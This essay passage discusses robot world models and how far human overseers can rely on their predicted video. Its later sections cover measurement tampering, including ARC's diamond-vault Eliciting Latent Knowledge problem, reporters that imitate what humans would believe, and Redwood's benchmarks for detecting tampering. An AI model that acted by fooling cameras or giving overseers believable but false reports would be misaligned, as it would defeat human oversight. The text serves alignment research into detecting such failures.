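V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes with only a tenth as many candidates. That is about 2 milliseconds per candidate for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. The planner compared both models' predictions with the goal in latent space, so drawing pictures doesn't explain the extra time. Most of it probably came from Cosmos's much larger network and its repeated denoising. The comparison covers only one video model, tested with far fewer candidates, so it doesn't show that video models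 are bad planners in general.

Someone overseeing this robot can look at the goal photograph and the value of *E* for each action, but neither shows what the robot would do to a hand between the cup and its destination.

### What a later decoder fills in

Assran and colleagues afterwards trained a decoder to rebuild real frames from the encoder's features, then applied it to V-JEPA 2-AC's predicted features so that people could inspect the forecasts. They deliberately used a simple network that processes one frame at a time and always draws the same picture from the same features. The backgrounds came out blurred, but the pictures showed the predicted cup moving with the arm when the gripper was closed and staying in place when the arm made the same movements with the gripper open. They also revealed an error, since the cup ended slightly lower than in the real recording.

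The decoder's limited capacity causes some of the blur. A shortage of numbers does not, because each frame's features contain 360,448 numbers (16 × 16 × 1,408), while the picture has 196,608 (256 × 256 × 3). What the features retain depends on the training.

A more powerful decoder could draw sharper pictures, but some of the detail would come from its training data rather than the agent's forecast. Suppose the features show that a thin metal object lies beside the cup, but not whether it is a knife or a spoon. If nine out of ten such objects in the training recordings were spoons, a decoder that samples its output would draw a sharp spoon nine times out of ten. An overseer would then approve a movement past an object that might be a knife. Decoding the same features several times could expose the guess, because the object would sometimes change, but this wouldn't work if the decoder always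 drew a spoon.

If a decoder was trained only on features of real frames, predicted features may also fall outside its training distribution. The decoder may then produce an ordinary-looking image from a prediction that corresponds to no possible scene.

### What the picture leaves out

The opposite error is harder to notice. Let *D* now stand for the decoder and π for the policy. Two latents *z* and *z*′ can give the same picture but different actions:

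*D*(*z*) = *D*(*z*′), but π(*z*) ≠ π(*z*′)

For example, one number in the latent might track a faint reflection that the policy uses as a sign of a wet floor. The reflection barely affects the decoder's pixel error, so the decoder may ignore that number. If it does, the robot will slow down in one forecast but not in another that differs only in that number, and the overseer won't see why.

Engineers can test for this by decoding a latent, encoding the picture again, and giving the result to the policy. If the policy's action changes, the picture may have lost information the policy needed, or the encoder may have failed on a blurred frame. If the action stays the same, the information survived, but possibly as a pattern of pixels too subtle for people to notice. The Minecraft trials with human players avoid this problem because people can use only what they see. But they show that the frames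 contain what a person needs, which may differ from what the policy uses.

Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-VLA*, measured what V-JEPA 2's features contain before any decoding. They trained small networks to estimate the positions of the arm and relevant objects, as well as lighting and background, from the features of V-JEPA 2 and of two encoders trained on still images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. V-JEPA 2's features gave the most accurate estimates of position and the least accurate of lighting and background. Adding them to a simple robot policy raised average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks from 62% to 69%. The features therefore seem to keep much of what a robot needs. A decoder would have to fill in more of the lighting and background from its own training, so an overseer may not be able to rely on the pictures for a hazard that shows up only as a shadow. To measure the loss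 from decoding, researchers could repeat the position estimates on the decoded pictures and compare the errors.

### The average of a left turn and a right turn

A single latent can be compatible with several futures, and a decoder may blend them. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Video-Mirai*, which trains a video generator so that its internal activations anticipate later frames. They trained a small network to reconstruct a future frame from the current segment's activations, and did this separately for a generator with the extra training and one without it. The reconstruction resembled the future frame when the generator had the extra training, but stayed closer to the current frame when it didn't.

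They then generated four continuations from the same moment with different random noise. In one example, the tail of a purple ermine ended up in a different place each time. The frame reconstructed from the single internal state resembled the average of the four.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the activations summarise what is about to happen instead of encoding one particular continuation. The picture alone is weak evidence for this. If a network minimises squared error and can't tell which future will follow, its best output is the average

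*x̂* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of future *i* and *x*ᵢ is its frame. The activations might distinguish all four tail positions or only record that the tail will move, and the reconstruction could look much the same.

Suppose a car is approaching a lorry that blocks the middle of the road, and is equally likely to turn left or right. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the car has a brightness of 0.2 and the road 0.6. In an average of the two futures, seen from behind the car, each place where the car might be has a brightness of

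0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

The viewer sees two half-transparent cars, one on each side of the lorry. From a camera inside the car, the two views of the street would overlap like a double exposure. If the car could turn by many angles, the copies would merge into a smear.

A viewer who knows about averaging can recognise two ghostly cars as a sign of uncertainty. But an unlikely future leaves hardly any trace. If the car turns right only 1% of the time, the brightness on that side is 0.596 instead of 0.6. The difference is about one step on a screen with 256 brightness levels, which nobody would see.

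Averaging before decoding can be more misleading than averaging afterwards. Suppose one number in the latent gives the car's sideways position, −2 metres for the left turn and +2 for the right. The average is 0, so the decoder draws a single, sharp image of the car heading straight for the lorry, even though the car turns in both futures.

V-JEPA 2-AC is trained to minimize absolute error rather than squared error, so its best prediction for each number in the forecast is the median of the possible values. If there is a 70% chance of a left turn and a 30% chance of a right turn, the median is always the left turn's value. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore forecast only the left turn, and the decoded video would not show the right turn at all.

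Dreamer samples its latents, so a decoded forecast shows either a left turn or a right turn instead of a blend of the two. As with other sampled videos, an overseer has to watch several forecasts to see both.

### Pixels or features

Researchers disagree about whether a world model's latents should have to reproduce the picture. Assran and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that they should not, because a model that predicts pixels has to deal with unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model that predicts features can ignore these details and concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

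The Dreamer papers give reasons for keeping reconstruction. In the first, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues accept that predicting rewards should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but expect reconstruction to help when data are limited and rewards are rare. In the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues acknowledge that complex 3D scenes contain details irrelevant to control, but note that single pixels may matter in some games. Dreamer 4 adds some evidence, because a policy that learned to imitate players did better when it started from the video-predicting world model than when it started from Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text. That experiment did not include a model that predicts features.

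Reconstruction helps an overseer because the training pushes the latent to contain what the picture shows, whereas a decoder added later doesn't affect the latent. The drawback is that the model uses capacity on details such as wallpaper and grass. Predicting features instead can make planning faster, but the overseer then needs a separate network to see any picture.

In *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) consider the form of a prediction less important than whether it constrains the action. They would accept video, geometry or latents, provided that the model also outputs how far ahead it is predicting, how uncertain the prediction is and under what conditions it holds. A risk score that makes a robot stop would meet their standard better than a sharp video that doesn't affect what the robot does.

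## Whether the agent's actions depend on the video it generates

When a robot generates a video of a cup landing in a box and then puts the cup there, the video may have guided the arm, or the network may have computed the motor commands without using the video, from the same photograph and instruction. In both cases the overseer sees a video that matches the action.

### Changing only the predicted future

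To tell these cases apart, engineers have to replace the predicted future, keep everything else the same, and check whether the action changes. Let *o* be the current observation, *g* the instruction, *V* the predicted future and ε the random noise from which the model generates the action *a*:

*a* = π(*o*, *g*, *V*, ε)

The video helps to explain the action only if a different future *V*′ gives a different action:

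π(*o*, *g*, *V*′, ε) ≠ π(*o*, *g*, *V*, ε)

The noise ε has to stay the same, because a new draw could change the action on its own. The action should also change to fit the new future. If *V* shows the cup going into a box on the left and *V*′ shows it going into a box on the right, replacing *V* with *V*′ should make the arm go right. If the arm freezes instead, the network has responded to the substitution, but perhaps only because the input was unlike anything in its training.

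*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar test for driving policies that write out their reasoning before they steer. The paper calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its path. If the reasoning is faithful, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text must produce a path that turns right, even if the camera images favour staying in the lane. Video can also be functional without being faithful, because learning to predict video may improve a robot's grasp even if the robot never uses a prediction when it acts.

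### What each design allows

A world action model divides its video and its actions into tokens, which are small blocks of numbers. A mask determines which tokens the network can use when it computes each of the others. If the mask keeps the future video from the action tokens, no change to that video can alter the action. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a study led by researchers at Samsung, compare six arrangements. The main possibilities are these:

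| Design | What the action part receives at run time | Can a changed video change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate, then act | current image, instruction and predicted future | yes |
| Joint generation | the same, but with the future still partly noise | yes |
| Actions first | current image and instruction | no |
| Video only in training | current image and instruction | no, because there is no video |

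For a robot that generates a video and then acts, the probability of an action is

*p*(*a* | *o*, *g*) = ∫ *p*(*V* | *o*, *g*) · *p*(*a* | *o*, *g*, *V*) d*V*

The action part still receives *o* and *g* directly. If it has learned to rely only on them, the last factor doesn't vary with *V*, and the robot acts as it would without the video. So the mask can rule out the video's influence on the actions but can't establish it.

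In joint generation, the video and the actions both start as noise, and the model removes the noise from both in parallel. The agent's rough movement therefore takes shape while the video is still unrecognisable.

An actions-first model chooses its commands and then generates a video of what they will cause. An overseer can use the video to see that a cup will fall, for example, but not why the robot chose those commands. Engineers could remove the video generator without changing any action, as they could with Dreamer's decoder.

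### Robots that skip the video

Generating video takes time, so Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fast-WAM* whether a robot needs to do it. They built a world action model by adding a one-billion-parameter action part to Wan2.2, a video generator with five billion parameters. During training, the model learns to predict both future video and actions, but an attention mask prevents the action tokens from using the future frames. At run time, the model processes only the current image and generates no future video.

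They also trained three other models: a joint version, a version that generates video before acting, and a version of Fast-WAM that never learned to predict video. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (video only in training) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint generation | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generate, then act | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video, even in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

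Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate it at run time. Leaving out the video at run time made little difference to performance, while leaving it out of training lowered performance by four to eight points. On a real robot that folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM chose its actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the version that generates video before acting. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it during training.

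The two policies have similar averages, but they evidently behave differently, because their results on some tasks are far apart. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62 of 100 attempts and the joint version in 3. The joint version did better at hanging up a mug, with 71 successes to Fast-WAM's 58.

Each version was also trained separately, so the comparison shows that a robot can learn these tasks without generating video of the future at run time, but not that a robot that does generate such video ignores it.

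### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

RoboTwin and LIBERO test a robot on tasks from its training. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. They trained two models with the same architecture, data and training budget, which differed only in whether the mask let the action tokens use the future tokens. Their *explicit* model generates a future with every batch of actions, while their *latent* model works like Fast-WAM and generates none.

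| Test | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Training on 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, with no data about them | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, after training on videos of them without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

On familiar tasks the two models are nearly equal, as Yuan and colleagues had found. Under the alterations in LIBERO-Plus, the explicit model leads by 14 points. The difference is largest in the last row. Both models' video parts had learned from footage of the new tasks, but the latent model's action part could hardly use what its video part had learned.

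*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark et al., 2026) found an even wider gap after training on DROID, whose recordings are far more varied than LIBERO's. On three simulated tasks absent from the training data, a Fast-WAM model succeeded in 9.2% of trials and a model that generates video before acting succeeded in 96.7%. On three real tasks, the rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. In the real task of putting three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM model placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never placed all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing it once.

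An overseer is most likely to need the video a robot generates in unfamiliar conditions, because there is little record of how the robot behaves in them. These results suggest that a robot's actions also depend more on its predicted future in such conditions. But they don't show which features of the predicted future affect the actions, or whether a person could see those features.

### One pass over noise

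Zhou and colleagues next tested how clear the video of the future has to be. Their explicit model normally runs its video part ten times for each batch of actions, removing some of the noise each time. In this test, they stopped the trained model's video part early. For the remaining steps, the action part kept using the last activations (internal values) from the video part.

In the first pass, the future tokens are pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, stopping after this pass already gave a success rate 8 to 90 points higher than the latent model's in each of four generalisation tests. The nine further passes, which turn the noise into clear frames, added at most 1.8 points and lowered success in one test. The clear frames that an overseer would watch therefore contributed almost nothing to the success rate. The experiment did not measure individual movements, so the later passes may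 still have affected the arm's route.

Pure noise contains no information about the future, so the gain must come from what the network computes when it receives that noise. The flow-matching loss suggests what this is. If *z* is the clean future and the network's input is only the noise ε, the current observation and the instruction, the prediction with the smallest average error is

*v* = ε − E[*z* | *o*, *g*]

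Subtracting this from the noise gives

ε − *v* = E[*z* | *o*, *g*]

which is the average of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A well-trained network therefore has to form a rough forecast in its first pass. Decoded into a picture, this average would be a blur, like the two half-transparent cars on either side of the lorry. The later passes settle on one future and draw it sharply.

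The noise is still necessary. When Zhou and colleagues trained versions with zeros in its place, success under perturbation fell from 87.5% to 65.3%, and success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They attribute this to the video generator's original training, in which it learned to process noisy frames and was never given blank ones.

They then built Simple-WAM, which makes just this one pass at run time. In half of its training examples the future tokens are pure noise, because that is the input it will receive at run time. Simple-WAM succeeded in 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus trials, 12 percentage points more than the explicit model. It takes 75 milliseconds per batch of actions, compared with 287 for the explicit model and 62 for the latent one. On a real two-armed robot in altered surroundings, it succeeded 69.2% of the time, while the latent model succeeded 25.2% of the time.

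Other results suggest that one pass over noise is not always enough. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a Fast-WAM model built on an older video generator access to such a pass, and its success on LIBERO-Plus rose only from 53.6% to 58.5%. It reached 76.7% with the further addition of a set of tokens called dynamics registers. During training, the registers learn to match a code that summarises how the scene changed between the current image and a later one. Information passes from the future tokens to the registers but not back, so the registers affect the action but would not affect any video generated from the future tokens.

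Kapoor and colleagues report that a policy conditioned on randomly drawn noise fits varied data such as DROID poorly. They point out that the noise in training is unrelated to the recorded future, so a demonstration in which the arm goes left may be paired with noise from which the model would generate an arm going right. Their method, iWAM, runs the generation process backwards to find the noise that would produce each recorded future, and trains the action part on activations from one pass over that noise. At run time it draws new noise, which corresponds to one particular future. In simulation on DROID tasks, iWAM came close to the success rate of the generate-then-act model with about a sixth of the delay.

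This method could help an overseer. In principle, engineers could run the full generation process from the noise that iWAM drew and show the overseer the resulting video of the predicted future. The robot would not have used these frames, but they would be linked to the input it did use.

### Long-WAM's undecoded futures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-WAM*, describe a robot model from Nvidia that generates part of a future and then stops. Its video part takes four denoising steps, from pure noise down to a noise level of 0.9. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, the result is

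*z*(0.9) = 0.1*z* + 0.9ε

If the numbers in the clean latent vary as much as the noise does, only about 1.2% of the variation in this mixture comes from the future video. The mixture would look like static if decoded directly. The action part uses activations computed from the mixture, which the model never turns into pixels.

Even so, predicting a partial future seems to help. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the model succeeded 94.5% of the time without any predicted future, 95.8% when it generated video and actions jointly, and 99.5% when it predicted the future before the actions. On RoboTwin, the corresponding rates were 92.0%, 93.6% and 94.4%. The rates again come from separate versions of the model, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

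An overseer who wanted to watch the future that Long-WAM predicts would need the remaining nine tenths of the noise removed. The extra steps would add details that the action part never received, such as whether the object beside the cup is a knife or a spoon. They would also add to the delay, which Long-WAM's developers have worked hard to cut to 107 milliseconds per batch of actions. Zhou and colleagues similarly gained speed by omitting the clear frames, without lowering the success rate. Unless somebody requires a visible video for oversight, engineers have good commercial reasons to leave it out.

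### Corrupting and reversing the future

Tang and colleagues came closer to a test that changes only the predicted future. They first trained two matched pairs of policies that differed in whether the action tokens could use the generated video. Access to the video raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 points in one pair and 14.9 in the other. On familiar tasks in RoboCasa-GR1, a benchmark for a simulated humanoid, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points. They point out that comparing separately trained policies can't establish whether the video affects the action, so they then altered the generated future inside the two policies that could use it.

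These policies represent the future as two slots, one earlier and one later. In one set of tests, the researchers mixed each slot with fixed noise at strengths of up to 0.50. In another, they swapped the two slots for part or all of the denoising process. They left the slot for the current image unchanged in both sets. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each change.

| Change to the future | Change in predicted actions | Fall in success |
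|---|---|---|
| Noise, all tasks | under 1% | none of any size |
| Reversed order, familiar tasks | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11 points |
| Reversed order, unfamiliar conditions | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32 points |

These results show that the generated future affects the agent's actions at run time. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of events in that future and tolerate errors in its exact content.

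The evidence about content is weaker than the evidence about order. If the researchers mixed the signals by weighted averaging, a slot that is half noise still has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, so much of the content survives. Models that generate video and actions jointly are also trained on noisy futures throughout. A policy that tolerates noise may therefore still depend on what the future contains.

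With only two slots, "order" means only which half comes first. Swapping the halves can also create a strange input, such as a future in which a cup is in the air before the robot's gripper has closed on it. Success could have fallen because the policy follows the sequence of events, or because it handles impossible sequences badly. Neither change gives the robot a believable alternative, such as the cup going into the other box, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would follow one.

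### When the picture succeeds and the action fails

Qiao and colleagues found that Cosmos3, which generates a robot's video and actions together, does not usually pair a video of success with actions that succeed. It should usually do so if the video and actions depend closely on each other. They ran 100 pairs of simulated attempts at each of four points in the model's training on demonstrations from a real arm. One video in each pair continued Cosmos3's own prediction, and the other was Ctrl-World's prediction of what the same actions would cause. An automatic classifier judged from the last frame of each video whether the task had succeeded.

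During training, the share of Cosmos3's own videos that showed success rose from 18% to 50%, while the share in Ctrl-World's videos stayed between 6% and 13%. The gap was 41 points at the last check. The network had apparently learned what a finished task looks like well before it learned to issue commands that finish one.

Both success rates in this gap are model predictions, however, and the real robot did better than Ctrl-World predicted, succeeding in 43.4% of trials on average after the same kind of training. The real trials may have used a different version of the model and different starting positions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that Ctrl-World or the classifier underestimated the robot's success, and that the gap between Cosmos3's videos and reality was smaller than 41 points. Even if the average rates matched, Cosmos3's videos might show success in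 attempts that fail and failure in attempts that succeed.

The repair rewarded agreement between the two videos and changed only the action part of Cosmos3, so it could not close the gap by making Cosmos3's own video show failure more often. It raised the mean success rate on the real arm to 75.1%. The gains were largest for nesting cups, from 33.3% to 83.3%, and for closing a laptop, from 22.0% to 68.0%. The success rate for putting a toy duck in a basket rose from 95% to 100%.

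Success did not always increase with agreement between the videos. In a separate experiment with the laptop, the reward kept rising during training, but the success rate that Ctrl-World predicted peaked after about ten updates and then fell.

After this repair, Cosmos3's video is probably a better guide to what the arm will do, but that doesn't show that the arm acts *because of* the video. The training rewarded a match between the video and the arm's actions, and the action part could learn to produce that match from the photograph and the instruction alone.

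### Agreement between reasons and actions

Foutter and colleagues describe the same limitation for written reasoning. They check whether each step in a driving policy's text fits the one before it, from the description of the scene to the planned path. A faithful policy has to pass these checks, but a policy can also pass them by choosing its path some other way and writing a justification that fits.

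It is hard even to get a policy's text to agree with its path. A policy trained only to imitate the recorded drivers produced fully consistent text and paths in 43.4% of test scenes in Germany. Another policy, which was also rewarded for consistency, reached 61.4%, but its paths were slightly less accurate. Google's Gemini both supplied the labels behind that reward and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges consistency.

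They then used an image editor to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The policy trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them, but its written reasoning responded appropriately in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to the hazard without an appropriate response in the written reasoning. The path and the reasoning both responded, for matching reasons, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. If each scene counts once, that is five scenes against three, too small a difference to show that one policy is better.

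This test changes the scene, which can affect the text and the path separately. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers would have to keep the scene the same and overwrite the text. The same applies to video, since adding a hand to the opening photograph may change both the robot's video and its movement without showing that one depends on the other.

### The future and the visible future

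The experiments support the claim that a robot's actions depend on the future its model predicts, at least in unfamiliar conditions. Robots do better when their action part can use activations from future tokens, and altering those tokens can change what the robot does. A further claim is that the actions depend on the *visible* future, meaning they would change if the things a person can see in the video changed. Simple-WAM shows how the first claim can hold without the second. Its action part depends on a forecast inside the network, and it generates no frames. If engineers generated frames from the same starting noise for an overseer, changing those frames would not affect the arm.

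How much a viewer can infer from the video therefore depends on the design. If the robot generates a video and then acts on it, the video may influence the action, so a video in which the gripper closes on a person's hand is a good reason to stop the robot. A video that shows no hand is weaker evidence that the action is safe, because the part of the model that chooses actions also receives the current image and may respond to something the video leaves out.

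When a model generates video and action jointly, the action takes shape while the frames are still noisy. Viewers can treat the broad course of events in the finished video, such as the arm going to the cup before the box, as some evidence of what influenced the action. Small details are weaker evidence, because they probably appeared too late to affect the movement.

If the model chooses its actions first, the video is a forecast of their consequences, and viewers can judge it by its accuracy, as they would footage from an outside simulator. With a robot like Fast-WAM, engineers could still run the video part separately and display the result. That video would show what the network has learned to expect after that kind of opening image and instruction. The robot's commands would be the same even if the video showed the cup falling on the floor.

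Engineers could test whether a robot that generates video before it acts depends on that video. They would put a box on each side of the cup, give an instruction that allows either box, and generate a video of the arm going to each one. They would then feed each video to the part of the model that chooses actions, with the same photograph and the same noise, and count how often the arm goes to the same box as in the video. To test whether the robot relies on its video to avoid harm, they could use two videos that differ only in whether a hand lies in the arm's path.

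## Predicted camera footage when the cameras can be tampered with

Even when a robot acts on its own predicted video, the video only predicts what a camera will record, and the robot can change the recording without doing its task. For example, a robot that is supposed to put a cup in a box could hold the cup between the camera and the box, at an angle that makes the cup look like it is inside. An accurate predicted video would show the same thing, so a robot that searches for actions whose predicted video shows the task done could choose this action.

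*Measurement tampering* means making sensors show a good outcome without causing it. It differs from false physics because the predicted footage can be correct in every pixel.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building that guards a diamond to explain the problem. The report was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The building has a camera and many locks, doors and other devices, all controlled by an AI system. A network called the *predictor* receives the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge how good some of this predicted footage looks, and another network learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

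Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent chose its moves in much the same way, and V-JEPA 2-AC also picks actions based on their predicted results.

The rating of a sequence of actions *a* is

*S*(*a*) = Σᵥ *p*(*V* | *o*, *a*) · *h*(*V*)

where *h*(*V*) is 1 if people would approve of the footage *V* and 0 if they wouldn't. The diamond itself doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one plan locks the doors and keeps the diamond safe in 95% of futures. Another plan makes the camera show an untouched diamond in 99% of futures, whether or not the diamond is there. The search chooses the second plan, because 0.99 is more than 0.95.

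A perfect predictor gives exactly these ratings, so accuracy doesn't protect against tampering and can even lead to a worse choice. A less accurate predictor might fail to predict that the trick works, show an empty pedestal, and give the plan a low rating. Fixes such as training on failed grasps bring predicted footage closer to real footage, but here the real footage is misleading too.

The same applies to an outside simulator. If a policy would fool its camera in the real world, an accurate video model generates the misleading footage that the camera would record. Unlike RoboTwin, the video model has no record of the cup's true position for engineers to check.

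With today's robot arms, misleading video probably results more often from a wrong prediction about friction than from a plan that fools the camera. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with more capable systems, whose plans are too complicated for people to follow.

### A network that answers questions

If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage that elaborate tampering produces, its latents must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching another network, the *reporter*, which reads the latents and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could reject a plan whenever the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

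Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model "knows". They count an answer as a failure only if the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor clearly used the correct information to make its forecast.

However, the latents may not contain every answer. If the camera's picture no longer comes from the room, the diamond's position has no effect on the footage, so tracking it does little to improve the predictor's accuracy. A reporter might then detect that the camera is not showing the real room but be unable to locate the diamond. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) partly supports this concern. In its experiments, the sensor readings a world model had to predict affected which physical quantities a simple probe could read from its latents.

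### Two reporters that pass the same training

People need to train the reporter on questions whose answers they are sure of. They could let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that they understand everything it does and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer correctly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's latents into terms that people use. For example, if the latents represent what is at each point in space, it locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

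Write *T*(*z*) for the translator's answer from the latents *z*, and *M*(*V*, *a*) for the simulator's answer from the footage and actions. In the easy cases, people's beliefs are correct, so

*T*(*z*) = *M*(*V*, *a*) = the human label

and both reporters have a training loss of zero. Their answers differ when a plan removes the diamond and the footage still shows it. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there, because a person watching would think so. If training has produced the simulator, asking it questions adds nothing to watching the video.

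Robot recordings with one action per situation have a similar flaw, since they can't show whether a model has learned to use the action. Here, mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, the translator's answers contradict those 50 labels and the simulator's match them, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because the problem is hard enough without mistakes.

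### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed training method by looking for a plausible situation in which it could produce a bad reporter, and they reject the method if they find one. This is a much stricter standard than engineers usually apply, and a rejected method may still work in practice. The researchers themselves find it plausible that training on easy cases would produce an honest reporter.

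One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses, and the operator uses number 9 while the watchers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the watchers gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all 100 would match the operator's labels. This second reporter would still fail when a plan relies on physics that no person understands.

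AI assistants might close that gap by teaching people what the predictor has learned. This could fail because acquiring knowledge by training a network can take far fewer resources than any process that also explains that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does, and the second could take far more resources to train. With the same resources, people might understand less than the predictor has learned.

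*Imitative generalization* is meant to avoid this by searching directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. However, the picture that gives the best predictions might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict the footage but not to tell whether the diamond was safe.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

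Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise some feature of the human simulator's calculations or answers.

| What training discourages | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | if the predictor is very large, translating it may be more complex still |
| long calculations | the translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | human reasoning may be cheap to imitate on the training questions |
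| use of the predictor's late results | the predictor computes the footage last | it may be clear early on that people will be fooled |
| working with many different predictors | a human simulator needs only the footage and actions, which any predictor can supply | a simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| inconsistent answers in similar scenes | a human simulator reports tampering only where people could detect it | a reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks |

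The penalty on late results fails if a thief first makes sure the camera will always show the diamond, and decides later whether to take it. At the moment of tampering, nobody can say whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that gains by answering early can say "safe" at that point, while the direct translator has to wait for the thief's decision.

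The Alignment Research Center also held a competition for new ideas, evaluating 30 proposals from 25 people and awarding a total of $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* describes one approach that rewards a reporter for giving more varied answers, since the direct translator can give different answers for two scenes that look the same. The counterexample is a reporter that gives varied but uninformative answers by using the latents as a source of random numbers to pick any state of the world that fits the footage.

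In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a solution that works in every case at about 50%. The title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) suggests that it has none. Even if the general problem can't be solved, detecting tampering might still be possible, because tampering has some structure that a detector can use.

### Redwood's tests for measurement tampering

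*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about that structure. Failed tampering often leaves traces. For instance, if a plan fools only one of two cameras, their pictures disagree. When an honest attempt fails, the measurements are usually all negative.

They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted* part, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* part also contains *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. A detector can train on both parts, but without the true outcomes for the untrusted part.

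| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a diamond object remains in a list after a short program runs | the list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents |
| Generated stories | whether an AI system in a story will reach its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks |
| Text properties | whether a text meets a given condition | three features of a rewritten version |
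| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | results of 5 to 10 test cases |

In each case, a language model first learned to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues then tried several ways to turn it into a tampering detector. They trained one probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model. They trained another to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones.

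A further method removes the information about whether the measurements look good. If *z* is the model's activation and *n* is a vector of length 1 that points from the average activation for untrusted examples with a negative measurement to the average for those with only positive ones, the method replaces *z* with

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *n*)*n*

It then trains a probe on the trusted examples. A linear probe can no longer use the direction that separates good-looking measurements from bad ones, so it might find the one that tracks the diamond instead.

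Detectors are scored by AUROC, here the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one. On the diamond dataset, the probe for disagreeing measurements scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness scored 0.91. Another method scored 0.89. It retrains the whole model to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive, but leaves every untrusted positive out of the training for that overall prediction.

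The fair comparison for the detection methods is a probe trained on the true outcomes, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the size of the gap. They write in one passage that no method comes close to that probe on the diamond dataset, and in another that four methods do. On the stories, the probe was nearly perfect, and they report in the results section that no detection method approached it. On text properties, the best methods beat the simple baselines but stayed well below the probe. On function correctness, they didn't even beat the baselines. Neither of these last two datasets contains cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, so they may be poor models of real tampering.

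One variation on the stories reproduced the human simulator on a small scale. The researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for disagreeing measurements then failed, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred.

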